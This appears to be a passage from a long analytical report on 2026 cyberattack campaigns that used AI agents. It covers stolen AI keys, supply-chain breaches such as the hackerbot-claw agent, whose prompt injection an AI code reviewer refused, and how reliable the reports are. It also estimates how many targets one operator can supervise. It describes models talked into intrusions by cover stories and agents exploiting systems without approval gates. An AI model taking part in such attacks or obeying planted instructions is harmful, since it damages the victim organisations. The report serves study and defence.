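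The criminal next used the same infrastructure to attack the roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one method slightly for each. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these attacks succeeded, so the companies belong in the "attempted" row of the broker table. The criminal's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get that access, and all of them failed.

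One of the criminal's workflows ran agents in parallel against one target at a time. The operator wrote a file defining the target, and the workflow sent out several agents at once for reconnaissance and attack. It re-tested their findings, reported the ones that gave working access, and moved on to the next target. Thirty companies in four days is a little over three hours each, so this workflow could have covered them one at a time, though Anthropic doesn't say that it did. The criminal also had an open-source testing platform whose agents attacked websites without supervision.

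The criminal attacked the thirty companies directly, but may have wanted many of them mainly as ways to reach Anthropic's model. Anthropic reports that other groups have looked for restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and programmes that give selected partners early access. If that was the plan here, the criminal was trying many suppliers to get to Anthropic's model, unlike the ShinyHunters affiliate, who broke into a single supplier to reach its customers.

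### Stolen AI keys

GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 used stolen AI keys for free computing and for cover, as the hacktivist GTG-50029 did. An attacker can also sell the keys. Anthropic says GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 took theirs from its customers' systems, not its own.

GTG-50014's affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed a company that provides online identity services and continued an attack on a non-profit. With the same key, frkoo also worked on a shop for stolen card data, whose web address imitated that of the French national police.

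Free computing matters more as an operator adds agents, because every agent adds to the bill. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to a victim's AI service in two minutes. CrowdStrike doesn't say in its summary what the requests were for, and they may not have involved intrusions. But they show how much AI use an attacker can charge to someone else before anyone intervenes.

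Attackers can also buy keys. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic credentials. It then sold the credentials to other resellers. Stolen keys may stop working as soon as their owners notice, so an operator who relies on them needs a steady supply.

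### Attacks on software suppliers in 2026

Open-source projects are suppliers too, since thousands of organisations may install their code automatically. Attackers compromised many such projects in 2026, but the evidence that they used AI varies widely.

The best evidence comes from an early case described in *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026). A GitHub account of that name attacked at least seven open-source projects between 21 February and 2 March, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The account's profile presented it as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for donations, so its owner had a reason to exaggerate.

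The attacks themselves are more convincing evidence of an AI agent. They used five techniques, and at one project the attacker made six attempts in 18 hours, changing the approach until the last two worked. Pillar Security, which examined the account's public records, thinks it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously. Datadog also calls the attacker an AI agent. A person could still have made some of the choices.

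Sharma's article gives the number of successes as "at least 4" in one place and "at least 6" in another. One attempt failed because an AI code reviewer, running on Claude, detected the instructions the attacker had planted for it and refused to follow them. The reviewer also lacked the permissions to carry them out. SC Media reports the attacker's claim that the account had scanned about 47,000 repositories. If that is true, the attacker attacked only a tiny fraction of them.

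The most serious breach was of Trivy, a security scanner that many organisations run while building their own software:

1. On 28 February hackerbot-claw stole a token from the project. Within twenty minutes the attacker was using it to change Trivy's code, and later took over the whole repository.
2. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials but missed some, according to Aqua Security (2026), the company behind Trivy.
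3. On 19 March an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish malicious versions of Trivy.
4. The criminal group TeamPCP spread from Trivy to other suppliers, including LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting software to AI models. By 24 March Mandiant had counted more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments, according to Dream's *TeamPCP* (2026).
5. In August the security firm CloudSEK linked about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured to more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations. The Hacker News (2026) warns that this is "not a victim count".

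Aqua treats the February theft and the March releases as stages of one attack. That doesn't prove TeamPCP ran hackerbot-claw, since criminals also sell and share credentials. The evidence of an AI agent comes from the first break-in. Most of the later spread needed no agents, because customers' systems installed the malicious code themselves and a self-spreading program carried it to more than 66 other packages.

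The evidence for AI is weaker in a campaign that followed in March and April. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces more than 500 malicious code contributions to one attacker, who opened over 475 of them in 26 hours. Wiz infers AI use from this pace and from how the code was adapted to each project's programming language. A script with a template for each language could have done much of that. The attacker also made basic mistakes, such as adding a Rust file to a Python project.

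This attacker targeted hundreds of suppliers directly. Fewer than 10% of over 450 attempts worked, mostly against small hobby projects where the stolen credentials soon expired. Well-known projects such as Sentry blocked the attacks. The attacker did compromise two packages that other developers could install, and the malicious code searched for AI keys along with other secrets. A successful attack on a supplier could therefore have helped pay for more agents.

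Other supplier attacks were at least as large, but there are no reports that the attackers used AI. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 software components in one day, and a North Korean group that planted malicious code in at least 131 packages of an AI framework. In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reports Amazon's view that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like. The article appears to concern the same North Korean group, but Amazon's view is about a general trend and doesn't establish that the group used AI in that attack.

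Two cases from November fit the same pattern. In *Check your GitHub repos*, Zorz (2026) describes a program that spread through stolen tokens and ran in more than 1,800 code repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), attackers also published two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, which was downloaded over 190,000 times a month. The victims' use of AI made the toolkit an attractive target, but it doesn't show how the attackers worked.

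### Do attackers prefer one route?

These cases can't show that agents make attackers prefer either route. Humans still set the targets in the operations Anthropic describes, and their next steps depended partly on the access they happened to have. A key in frkoo's collection might give access to a single shop or to a software company with thousands of customers.

Some attackers used both routes. The Russian group GTG-20006 attacked ministries directly but went through hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach travellers. The hacktivist GTG-50029 attacked political parties and the software platforms those parties used.

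A security test suggests the same thing. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that researchers at the start-up Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic under its bug-bounty programme, then deployed agents that got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. Anthropic confirmed the breach but accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules. The agents seem to have gone through a supplier's software because that was where they found a weakness.

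Whether operators appear to prefer direct attacks or shared suppliers can also depend on what an analyst counts. The ShinyHunters affiliate's breach of the software provider was one intrusion, but it affected about 200 customers. An analyst who counts intrusions will find mostly direct attacks, while one who counts affected organisations in the same cases may find that most were reached through a supplier.

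CrowdStrike makes a similar inference about software registries, the public libraries from which developers install packages. Of the threats it identified in registries in the first half of 2026, 87% involved npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and CrowdStrike took this as a sign that attackers prefer it. It gives plausible reasons, including npm's scale and automatic installation. But the share also depends on how many packages each registry holds and how closely researchers watch it. The report uses CrowdStrike's own intelligence up to 30 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the autumn campaigns with ARTEX and Cairn.

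A fair comparison of the two routes would need to include failed attempts, but attacks on suppliers often become public only when they succeed. The campaign that Wiz traced is unusual because its failures were visible on GitHub. The comparison would also need attackers with similar skill and initial access, working in the same period. It should measure the operator's hours and the full cost of the AI to reach the same result, such as usable stolen data or a ransom payment.

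Customers whose data a supplier held should be counted separately from customers whose own networks the attacker entered. An estimate of how often an attack works should treat 200 customers of one supplier as a single observation, because the same break-in exposed them all.

The choice of route can also affect how long the attacker keeps access. A supplier can sometimes shut the attacker out of every customer's data with one repair, while 200 brokers attacked directly would each have to remove the attacker themselves. But if the supplier's repair is incomplete, as it was at Trivy, every customer remains at risk.

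## How far can the reports be trusted, and how typical are these campaigns?

Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from AI developers, security firms, cloud companies and governments. Each sees only part of an attack, and most have a stake in how people understand it. We also know only about campaigns that somebody noticed and chose to report, and these may differ a lot from the rest.

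### What each reporter can see

Suppose an operator has sent agents into the invented insurance broker's network. The developer of the agents' model can see the operator's prompts, the commands the model outputs and the text that comes back, so it is the best source on who decided what. But it knows the broker only through that text. If an agent reports that it has copied the payroll database, the developer can't log in and check. It also loses sight of the operator when he switches to another company's model, works by hand or sells the files.

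Some details in developers' reports are only the attackers' own claims. In its September 2026 report, for example, Anthropic writes that one of the criminals it groups under GTG-50014 claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same criminal had broken into and extorted.

A security firm whose software runs on the broker's machines sees the sign-ins, the commands and the copied files. It often can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent was responsible, although speed or a distinctive tool may give a clue. In Kaspersky's case, the program on the victim's machine contained no AI. Microsoft sees similar evidence across many thousands of cloud customers, which helps it see how widely an attack has spread but doesn't show what the attacker told the agents.

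An investigator who finds the attacker's server can see much more of both sides, but only what is still stored on it. The criminal who attacked online retailers had deleted more than half of the Cairn projects before Gambit could study them. TrendAI could describe how CyberStrikeAI divided its work among 44 agents but did not identify the models behind them, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

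Even a detailed reconstruction can leave the attacker's identity uncertain. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code inside six organisations in late June. Gambit established that the operator asked Claude which of one victim's databases mattered most, that Claude ranked them, and that the operator took one of the two database copies Claude had prepared. But it linked the operator to The Gentlemen, a known ransomware operation, with only medium confidence.

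Governments can combine victims' reports with secret intelligence, though they often publish neither. Lawfare's *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* notes that intelligence agencies and military commands hold most of the data needed to count cyber operations. Governments also depend on what victims tell them. US federal agencies must report incidents to CISA, while companies that run critical infrastructure mostly do so voluntarily. CISA has now revised its reporting form to help analysts recognise when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). This should make counts of campaigns more accurate, but it will help less in establishing the role of AI, because victims can report that an AI agent carried out an attack only if they can tell it from a person.

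### The attackers who made mistakes

Many of these campaigns came to light because the attackers were careless. Amazon, Gambit, CrowdStrike and Fagerland all learned much of what they know from servers or consoles that attackers had left open to the internet.

In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had observed of an attacker using AI to find and exploit weaknesses without human intervention. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google had found an exposed server with an agent framework called exploit_agent. The framework compared software before and after security updates to work out what had been fixed, then wrote exploits for systems that hadn't installed the updates. Google inferred from the server's activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The discovery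 is good evidence of what the framework could do, but the operator's apparent interest in those websites doesn't confirm that any were breached.

Careless attackers are also easier for developers to investigate. According to Anthropic, the ShinyHunters affiliate frkoo exposed the address of one of his servers, several access tokens for his Telegram bots and a proxy with its password written into it.

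Careful attackers may therefore be missing from the record, and it is hard to say how their absence biases the reports. They may be more skilled and get more out of their agents, in which case the reports understate what agents can do. Or they may avoid agents because agents generate a lot of detectable network activity, and then the reports overstate how much attackers rely on agents. Both could be true of different groups.

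The choice of model also affects which attackers get caught. Some of the models connected to Exploit_agent ran locally, so no AI developer could monitor the prompts sent to them. Anthropic can report only on people who use Claude, and it has published unusually many cases, so Claude's prominence in the known campaigns is weak evidence that attackers prefer it.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, called the cases known in May 2026 the likely "tip of the iceberg", according to The Telegraph India's *Google says hackers used artificial intelligence to exploit software flaw*. He is probably right that there are many more, since luck often played a part in finding these. But nobody can use cases found this way to work out how many remain undiscovered.

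### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

Anthropic describes its published cases as its most notable and novel. The study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues is the best source for a more ordinary sample of misuse, but that sample is also selective. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the accounts over a year, and the researchers kept only the 832 for which they had enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK.

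They summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations. The median account had used AI for 16 different techniques.

On this evidence, campaigns in which agents move through a victim's network are a small minority of misuse. Only 54 accounts had used Claude for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all the observations. The true share of these campaigns could be lower, because the selection may favour users of agents. An agent's session contains commands and results, which are probably easier to map than a conversation in which someone asks for advice. That could also have raised the share of accounts that misused Claude Code, which was 80%. The true share of these campaigns could also be higher, because an attacker who used Claude to write malware and another model to move between machines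 would not be among the 54.

The study also counts each account as one actor. Some groups use many accounts, as GTG-1002 did, so the 832 accounts may belong to fewer actors.

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components because an attack fails if an essential one is missing. Anthropic chose addition to catch users early, such as someone who has built working malware with the model's help but shows no sign of having a victim. With hypothetical marks of 8 for the actor, 8 for the model's help and 0 for impact, multiplication would give that user zero, while addition would give 16 out of 30.

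As a result, the score measures how worrying a case is, and the researchers say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account can score well above zero without having harmed anyone.

This matters for the study's most quoted result, that the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Part of the rise seems to reflect a real change in what people asked for. Attempts to list the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other capabilities fell by 12%. People usually list accounts and copy out data once they are inside a network, so this suggests more use of AI during live intrusions.

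But these changes are small compared with a jump of 23 percentage points. If many accounts scored just below the medium-risk threshold, a small change in behaviour could have moved them above it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The rise therefore doesn't measure how many more organisations attackers breached.

The researchers found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. The finding is partly circular, because the scoring gives extra weight to techniques such as lateral movement. More surprisingly, people who used only the ordinary chat interface had much the same risk profile as people who used agentic coding tools. This could mean that agents add little, but a method based on lists of techniques probably misses most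 of what they add, because the researchers attribute GTG-1002's maximum score of 100 to the way it chained ordinary techniques together.

### A public database of 289 incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a database that draws on reports about every company's models. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built it in the autumn of 2026. On 17 November it listed 289 operations since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it.

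It covers much more than intrusion campaigns. All five incidents from 2023 involve fake voices or video, including a cloned voice in a staged kidnapping. The database sorts its entries in several ways:

| What the database records | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **Evidence that attackers used AI** | |
| Confirmed | 146 |
| Strong | 110 |
| Suspected | 33 |
| **AI's role** | |
| Ran on its own | 25 |
| Semi-autonomous | 67 |
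| Assisted a human | 197 |
| **Independent publishers** | |
| Two or more | 57 |
| One | 201 |
| Known only through an incident database | 31 |

An incident counts as confirmed if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts. The evidence counts as strong if a credible security firm infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. Suspected cases are plausible but rest on thin evidence, such as a single second-hand source or the attacker's own claim.

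These grades apply only to the use of AI, so a confirmed incident can still have an inflated victim count or a doubtful claim of autonomy. A confirmed grade also doesn't require a second source. Only 57 incidents have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents lack a second one.

The yearly count of incidents rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 incidents, 13 of those from 2025 and 79 of those from 2026.

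The number of attacks may have grown at a different rate from the number of reports. If investigators noticed and published one attack in ten in 2025 and one in five in 2026, the 80 reports from 2025 would represent 800 attacks and the 177 from 2026 would represent 885. Attacks would then have grown by about a tenth while reports more than doubled. These detection rates are invented, but investigators have clearly been looking harder. Nobody could have searched for exposed ARTEX consoles before July 2026, and several firms were doing so by November. Attacks could also have grown faster than reports, if agents help attackers finish before anyone notices.

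Reports also arrive in batches. Five of the 27 incidents from 2024 fall in February, and all five come from a joint disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft about different state groups' use of ChatGPT. Media interest affects any count based on published accounts. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news coverage automatically, notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

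The size of a second database depends heavily on what counts as an entry. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the Orca AI Incident Archive held 354 entries about AI agent security in September 2026, but only 127 involved confirmed damage. The rest included research, policy news and newly found weaknesses. Only 51 entries concerned agents used as weapons. September had the most entries, but the archive can add older cases later, so the recent trend may change.

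The number of available tools is an even poorer guide to attacks. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts 154 open-source agent frameworks for offensive security. According to published reports, 14 of them have been used in real attacks, and seven are connected to confirmed breaches.

### Commercial interests and borrowed evidence

Most of the companies behind these reports sell something that the reports make more attractive. Security firms sell protection, while Anthropic sells models, including to defenders, and has views on regulation, which fed the dispute over its GTG-1002 report. The Orca archive also comes from a business connected with a commercial gateway for AI models. These interests don't always favour exaggeration, because a developer that publishes a case also admits that criminals used its product. It therefore has reasons to stay silent or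 to stress how quickly it banned them.

The interest is clearest in claims to have found the "first" or "biggest" attack. Lawfare noted that several companies had claimed the biggest cyberattack in history in the same year, with no common measure of size. The label "first autonomous attack" has the same problem, because it depends on how much human work the speaker overlooks.

Descriptions of the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government differ on how autonomous it was. Dream, an Israeli security company, reported the attack, which is the four-day intrusion with 85 compromised accounts that Paubox summarised. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* makes the strongest claim in its title. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* quotes Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore. He preferred the more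 cautious "near-autonomous", despite his obvious interest in alarming customers, because people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework.

Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. The AI Incident Database lists many news articles about GTG-1002, but nearly all of them trace back to Anthropic's account. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classifies the campaign as an incident with realised harm based on such articles.

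Security firms also repeat one another. Check Point published a 56-page report in July 2026, and according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, two of the report's main examples of autonomous attacks were GTG-1002 and the breach of nine Mexican agencies, which Anthropic and Gambit had already described. Check Point has a large customer base and says it analyses about 200 million blocked attacks a day, but that doesn't make either account more certain.

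Some claims that attackers used AI have no direct evidence. After an attack hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October 2026, there was much speculation that the attackers had used AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed it. The security firm Claroty used AI to develop working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. This makes the speculation plausible, but the attackers could have done the work without AI.

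### What makes a claim credible

The most useful support for a report comes from someone with separate access to the evidence, as happened with Aur0ra's logs. Gambit and CloudSEK both studied material from the gang's server, and part of the chat data was still online when Reuters examined it. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) could therefore quote the agent and identify victims without relying on either firm. CloudSEK's figure of at least 20 victims is weaker because it comes from the gang's own claims and includes attacks that may not have involved AI.

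Even genuine logs need careful reading, because they can contain forecasts as well as outcomes. The Cursor agent predicted that one attack's chance of success was "VERY HIGH". In the attack on Taiwan, the framework predicted a 99% chance of success for one method, then recorded that it had worked for 98.8% of accounts. The 98.8% figure describes an outcome, but it comes from the attackers' own software.

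Victims can check such outcomes in their own systems. In Fagerland's Cairn case, four businesses acknowledged incidents. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that other victims listed in the data didn't answer Reuters. These few confirmations make the whole list more believable, but they can't prove every entry. Taiwan's digital ministry also confirmed an AI-assisted attack, without naming the country responsible.

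The table below grades the evidence that each of the main campaigns took place and involved AI. "Corroborated" means a victim, an authority or a second investigator supports an important part of the account with its own evidence. "Single source" means one organisation describes evidence it holds, and "thin" means the link to AI rests on anonymous statements. GTG-1002 would move up a grade if one of its victims published a matching account.

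| Campaign | Grade | Main support | Least certain point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, over 1,200 websites | Corroborated | Fagerland watched the attacks, Reuters reviewed the activity, and some victims acknowledged incidents | Total number of compromises and whether the hacker took data |
| South Korean financial firms | Corroborated | CrowdStrike found session histories, and an official confirmed traces of ARTEX at one bank | The attacker's identity |
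| Taiwan's government | Corroborated | Dream studied the attackers' logs, and the ministry confirmed an AI-assisted attack | Degree of autonomy |
| Aur0ra | Corroborated | Gambit and Reuters both read the chat logs | How much the agent contributed to each breach |
| Storm-0940 | Corroborated for the intrusions | Microsoft and Huntress both observed the sign-ins | Which steps agents carried out |
| GTG-20006 | Corroborated in part | Microsoft separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks | AI's role, which only Anthropic describes |
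| Online retailers | Single source | Gambit had the operator's server and found malicious code on live websites | Some of the 27 compromises |
| Mexican government | Single source | Gambit reconstructed the commands and prompts | Number of records, for which published totals differ |
| FortiGate | Single source | Amazon examined the actor's server | Number of organisations behind the 600 devices |
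| Vapor Panda | Single source | CrowdStrike observed activity after entry at nine organisations | The claim of about 140 compromises |
| GTG-1002 | Single source | Anthropic saw the use of its model | AI's share of the work |
| GTG-2002, GTG-10007, GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 | Single source | Anthropic saw the use of its model | What happened outside Claude |
| Six-hour credential theft | Single source | Google investigated the intrusion | Number of organisations affected |
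| US agencies, December 2026 | Thin | Unnamed officials linked the breaches to ARTEX | Whether the attackers used agents at all |

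## How many targets can one human operator supervise?

The number of targets one operator can supervise depends on how long the agents can work alone and how much of the operator's time they take when they can't. The best public figures come from GTG-1002. Two examples of its work imply a ceiling of between seven and 121 targets, while Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the effort implies five to ten.

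### The decisions left to humans

Five kinds of decision mostly stayed with people in the reported campaigns:

| Decision | Kind of work | When it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Setup | Once per target, or once for a whole list |
| Approving exploitation | Approval gate | When the agents find a promising weakness |
| Authorising the use of stolen credentials | Approval gate | When the agents want to go further into a network |
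| Choosing what to take or keep | Approval gate | When the agents have found data |
| Turning access into money or intelligence | Work after the intrusion | At each victim worth pursuing |

GTG-1002 had all three approval gates, but attackers can remove them. One of GTG-50020's workflows tested and exploited weaknesses in live websites without supervision. Attackers have been slower to delegate the first and last decisions. Anthropic describes choosing targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results as the decisions that matter most to the humans. Some campaigns partly delegate even these. GTG-10007's agents added new targets within categories that the operators had set, and GTG-2002's agent suggested ransom amounts.

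Operators also do setup and repair work besides approving actions. Before an attack, they build the agent framework and write the cover story that persuades the model to take part. Later, they fix whatever stops working. In GTG-20006's phishing operation, the operator stepped in mainly to rewrite the agents' instructions. Repair can be more disruptive than an approval gate because a broken framework can hold up every target instead of just one.

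The amount of supervision also depends on how far the attacks get. The operator who attacked the insurance broker had 200 firms on his list, tried to enter 70, compromised nine and took data from five. If he spent six minutes approving each attempt, ten minutes reviewing credentials at each compromised firm, and twelve minutes choosing data at each firm he took it from, supervision would take nine and a half hours, or less than three minutes for each firm on the list. Each firm he took data from would take 28 minutes. He can therefore supervise a much longer list if most of his attacks fail early.

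### A formula from robotics

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem in the 2000s, when they wanted one person to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. For AI agents, fan-out is the number of agents or tasks one operator can keep usefully busy.

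Olsen and Goodrich start from the share of a person's attention that each robot needs. If a robot needs a fifth of someone's time, that person can run five of them. The share is the time spent on an intervention, divided by the length of the whole cycle of intervention and unattended work. Fan-out is one divided by that share, which works out as:

**Fan-out = 1 + (time an agent works unattended ÷ time each intervention takes)**

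*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) gives the same formula and explains where the 1 comes from. If three interventions fit into the time that one robot can work alone, the person can look after three other robots during that time, making four robots including the first.

Suppose an agent can work in the broker's network for two hours before it needs six minutes of the operator's time. In those two hours the operator can spend six minutes on each of twenty other agents, so his fan-out is 21.

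The formula assumes that the robots are alike and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects how well another performs. Attacks on unrelated firms roughly fit this description, but agents working in the same network usually don't, because one may need a password that another has found.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a version of the formula without the 1, dividing the time a robot is active by the time the person spends on it. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while it receives instructions. An agent at an approval gate has stopped, so the version without the 1 gives 20 for the broker example instead of 21. The difference matters only when fan-out is very low.

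### What GTG-1002's task times imply

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 gives times for two tasks. In the first, the agents spend one to four hours finding a weakness, developing an exploit, entering the network and exploring it, while the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In the second, the agents spend two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spends five to twenty minutes on review and approval.

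The lowest fan-out comes from combining the shortest agent time with the longest human time, and the highest from doing the opposite:

| Figures used | Lowest fan-out | Highest fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in: 1–4 hours of agent work, 2–10 minutes of human work | 1 + 60 ÷ 10 = 7 | 1 + 240 ÷ 2 = 121 |
| Taking data: 2–6 hours of agent work, 5–20 minutes of human work | 1 + 120 ÷ 20 = 7 | 1 + 360 ÷ 5 = 73 |
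| Human share of 10–20%, read as time | 1 + 80 ÷ 20 = 5 | 1 + 90 ÷ 10 = 10 |

The extremes in the first two rows are probably unrealistic. Four hours of agent work should usually produce more to review than one hour, so the two-minute reviews probably followed the shorter runs. If the shortest reviews followed the shortest runs and the longest reviews followed the longest runs, the range narrows to 25–31 for breaking in and 19–25 for taking data. Anthropic doesn't say whether longer runs had longer reviews.

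The last row uses Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Anthropic didn't define effort, and it may not have meant time. If it meant time, an operator could handle at most ten targets.

These numbers are all upper limits, because the formula assumes that the operator never rests, never loses track and always finds the next agent ready just as he finishes with the last. Anthropic also presents the task times only as examples, without an average or number of cases. We can't tell from GTG-1002 which range is closer, because the number of operators is unknown. At a fan-out of five to ten, attacking all thirty targets at once would have taken three to six operators, but fewer would have been enough if the group attacked them at different times.

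### Why the two estimates differ

The task times cover only the operator's reviews and approvals. They exclude choosing the target, preparing the agents and any later checking of the agents' claims, which could also count as human effort.

A small amount of this work could explain the gap. Suppose the agents spend twelve hours on one target and stop at five gates, and the operator spends six minutes at each. He spends half an hour on the target, which is 4% of the total time, and his fan-out is 25. If he also spends 45 minutes preparing the attack and 45 minutes checking results, his share rises to 14% and his fan-out falls to seven. Those 90 minutes are invented, but they show how the two estimates could both be correct.

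Work on the framework is harder to assign to a target. If an operator spends 100 hours building the framework, that work adds ten hours per target when it is used against ten targets, and six minutes per target when it is used against a thousand. An average that includes this work will therefore make a campaign with few targets look more dependent on people than one with many, even if the agents need the same supervision in both.

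### Why operators fall short of the ceiling

Switching between targets also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into four parts: choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They expected working out the robot's situation to limit fan-out the most, however capable the robots were. This also gets harder as robots are added, so each intervention takes longer and the formula overestimates fan-out.

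An operator who returns to the broker's network after two hours on other firms has to remember or look up which passwords work and what the agents have tried. GTG-1002's agents kept structured notes, which would have made this quicker. Six minutes may still be too little to decide what to do in an unfamiliar network, and an operator who approves whatever the agents recommend isn't supervising them much.

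Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula by having people steer up to 18 simulated robots through mazes, with prizes for the fastest. On average, 1.5 of the simplest robots were active at a time, compared with 5.1 of the robots that planned their own way round nearby obstacles. That second type averaged 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles, so the difficulty of the task also mattered a great deal. If agents behave similarly, one operator should be able to supervise more attacks on poorly defended shops than on banks.

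The researchers had first predicted fan-out from how long each robot could run alone, but the predictions were too high. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. The simulated robots never crashed, so people had more reason to trust them than they would have to trust real ones.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. The paper found that the two most common models overestimated fan-out, and that people fell further below the ceiling as the difference between those two times grew. An operator could lose out by interrupting agents that were doing well or by leaving them alone after they had gone wrong.

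Agents also have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people who supervised four simulated military drones. A drone might wait because the person was busy with another one, or because the person hadn't noticed that it needed help. They added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

**Fan-out = 1 + time unattended ÷ (time per intervention + waiting time)**

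In the broker example, an average wait of twelve minutes would cut the operator's fan-out from 21 to less than eight.

In the experiment, waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the delay came from problems that people hadn't noticed. The reduction was smallest with the most automated software, which carried out the drones' attacks itself unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds. With a version that only made recommendations, people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, so advice doesn't necessarily free up an operator's attention.

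The experiment had only twelve participants, three for each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying its numbers to other tasks. The general problem probably also applies to agents, but the percentages may not.

Delays also matter less to most attackers than to drone pilots. A neglected drone can fly into danger, while an agent waiting for approval can often be left overnight. In Kaspersky's CyberStrikeAI case, the agent was probably idle for most of three or four days, and the operators still compromised the accounts that controlled the network. The risk is that someone notices the intrusion or changes a stolen password before the attacker returns.

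An attacker can also supervise more targets by accepting worse results. In the model of Crandall and colleagues, the operator decides how far a robot's performance may fall before they step in. A lower standard lets each robot run alone for longer, so one person can manage more of them. A criminal who will take data from any shop can accept many failed attacks, while a spy who needs access to one particular ministry has more reason to step in when an attack is going badly. The criminal could therefore supervise many more of the same agents than the spy could.

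### BOSSAI: one operator and twelve agents

The BOSSAI campaign, named by the cybersecurity company Acronis, shows that an operator can remove approval gates and still have a lot to do. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, one person built a system of twelve AI agents and used it to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities, military systems, online shops and gambling sites. Acronis found no specific aim beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, presumably for money.

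The evidence came from the operator's server, which at first looked like a badly configured development machine. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and victims' data. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that Acronis is highly confident the operator is a single person in Hualien City, Taiwan.

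The twelve agents had separate roles that sometimes overlapped. Some built and maintained the system, while others scanned for weaknesses or attacked. Acronis describes them as working together, but they couldn't communicate directly, so the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* similarly describes him as sitting "in the middle" of the agents.

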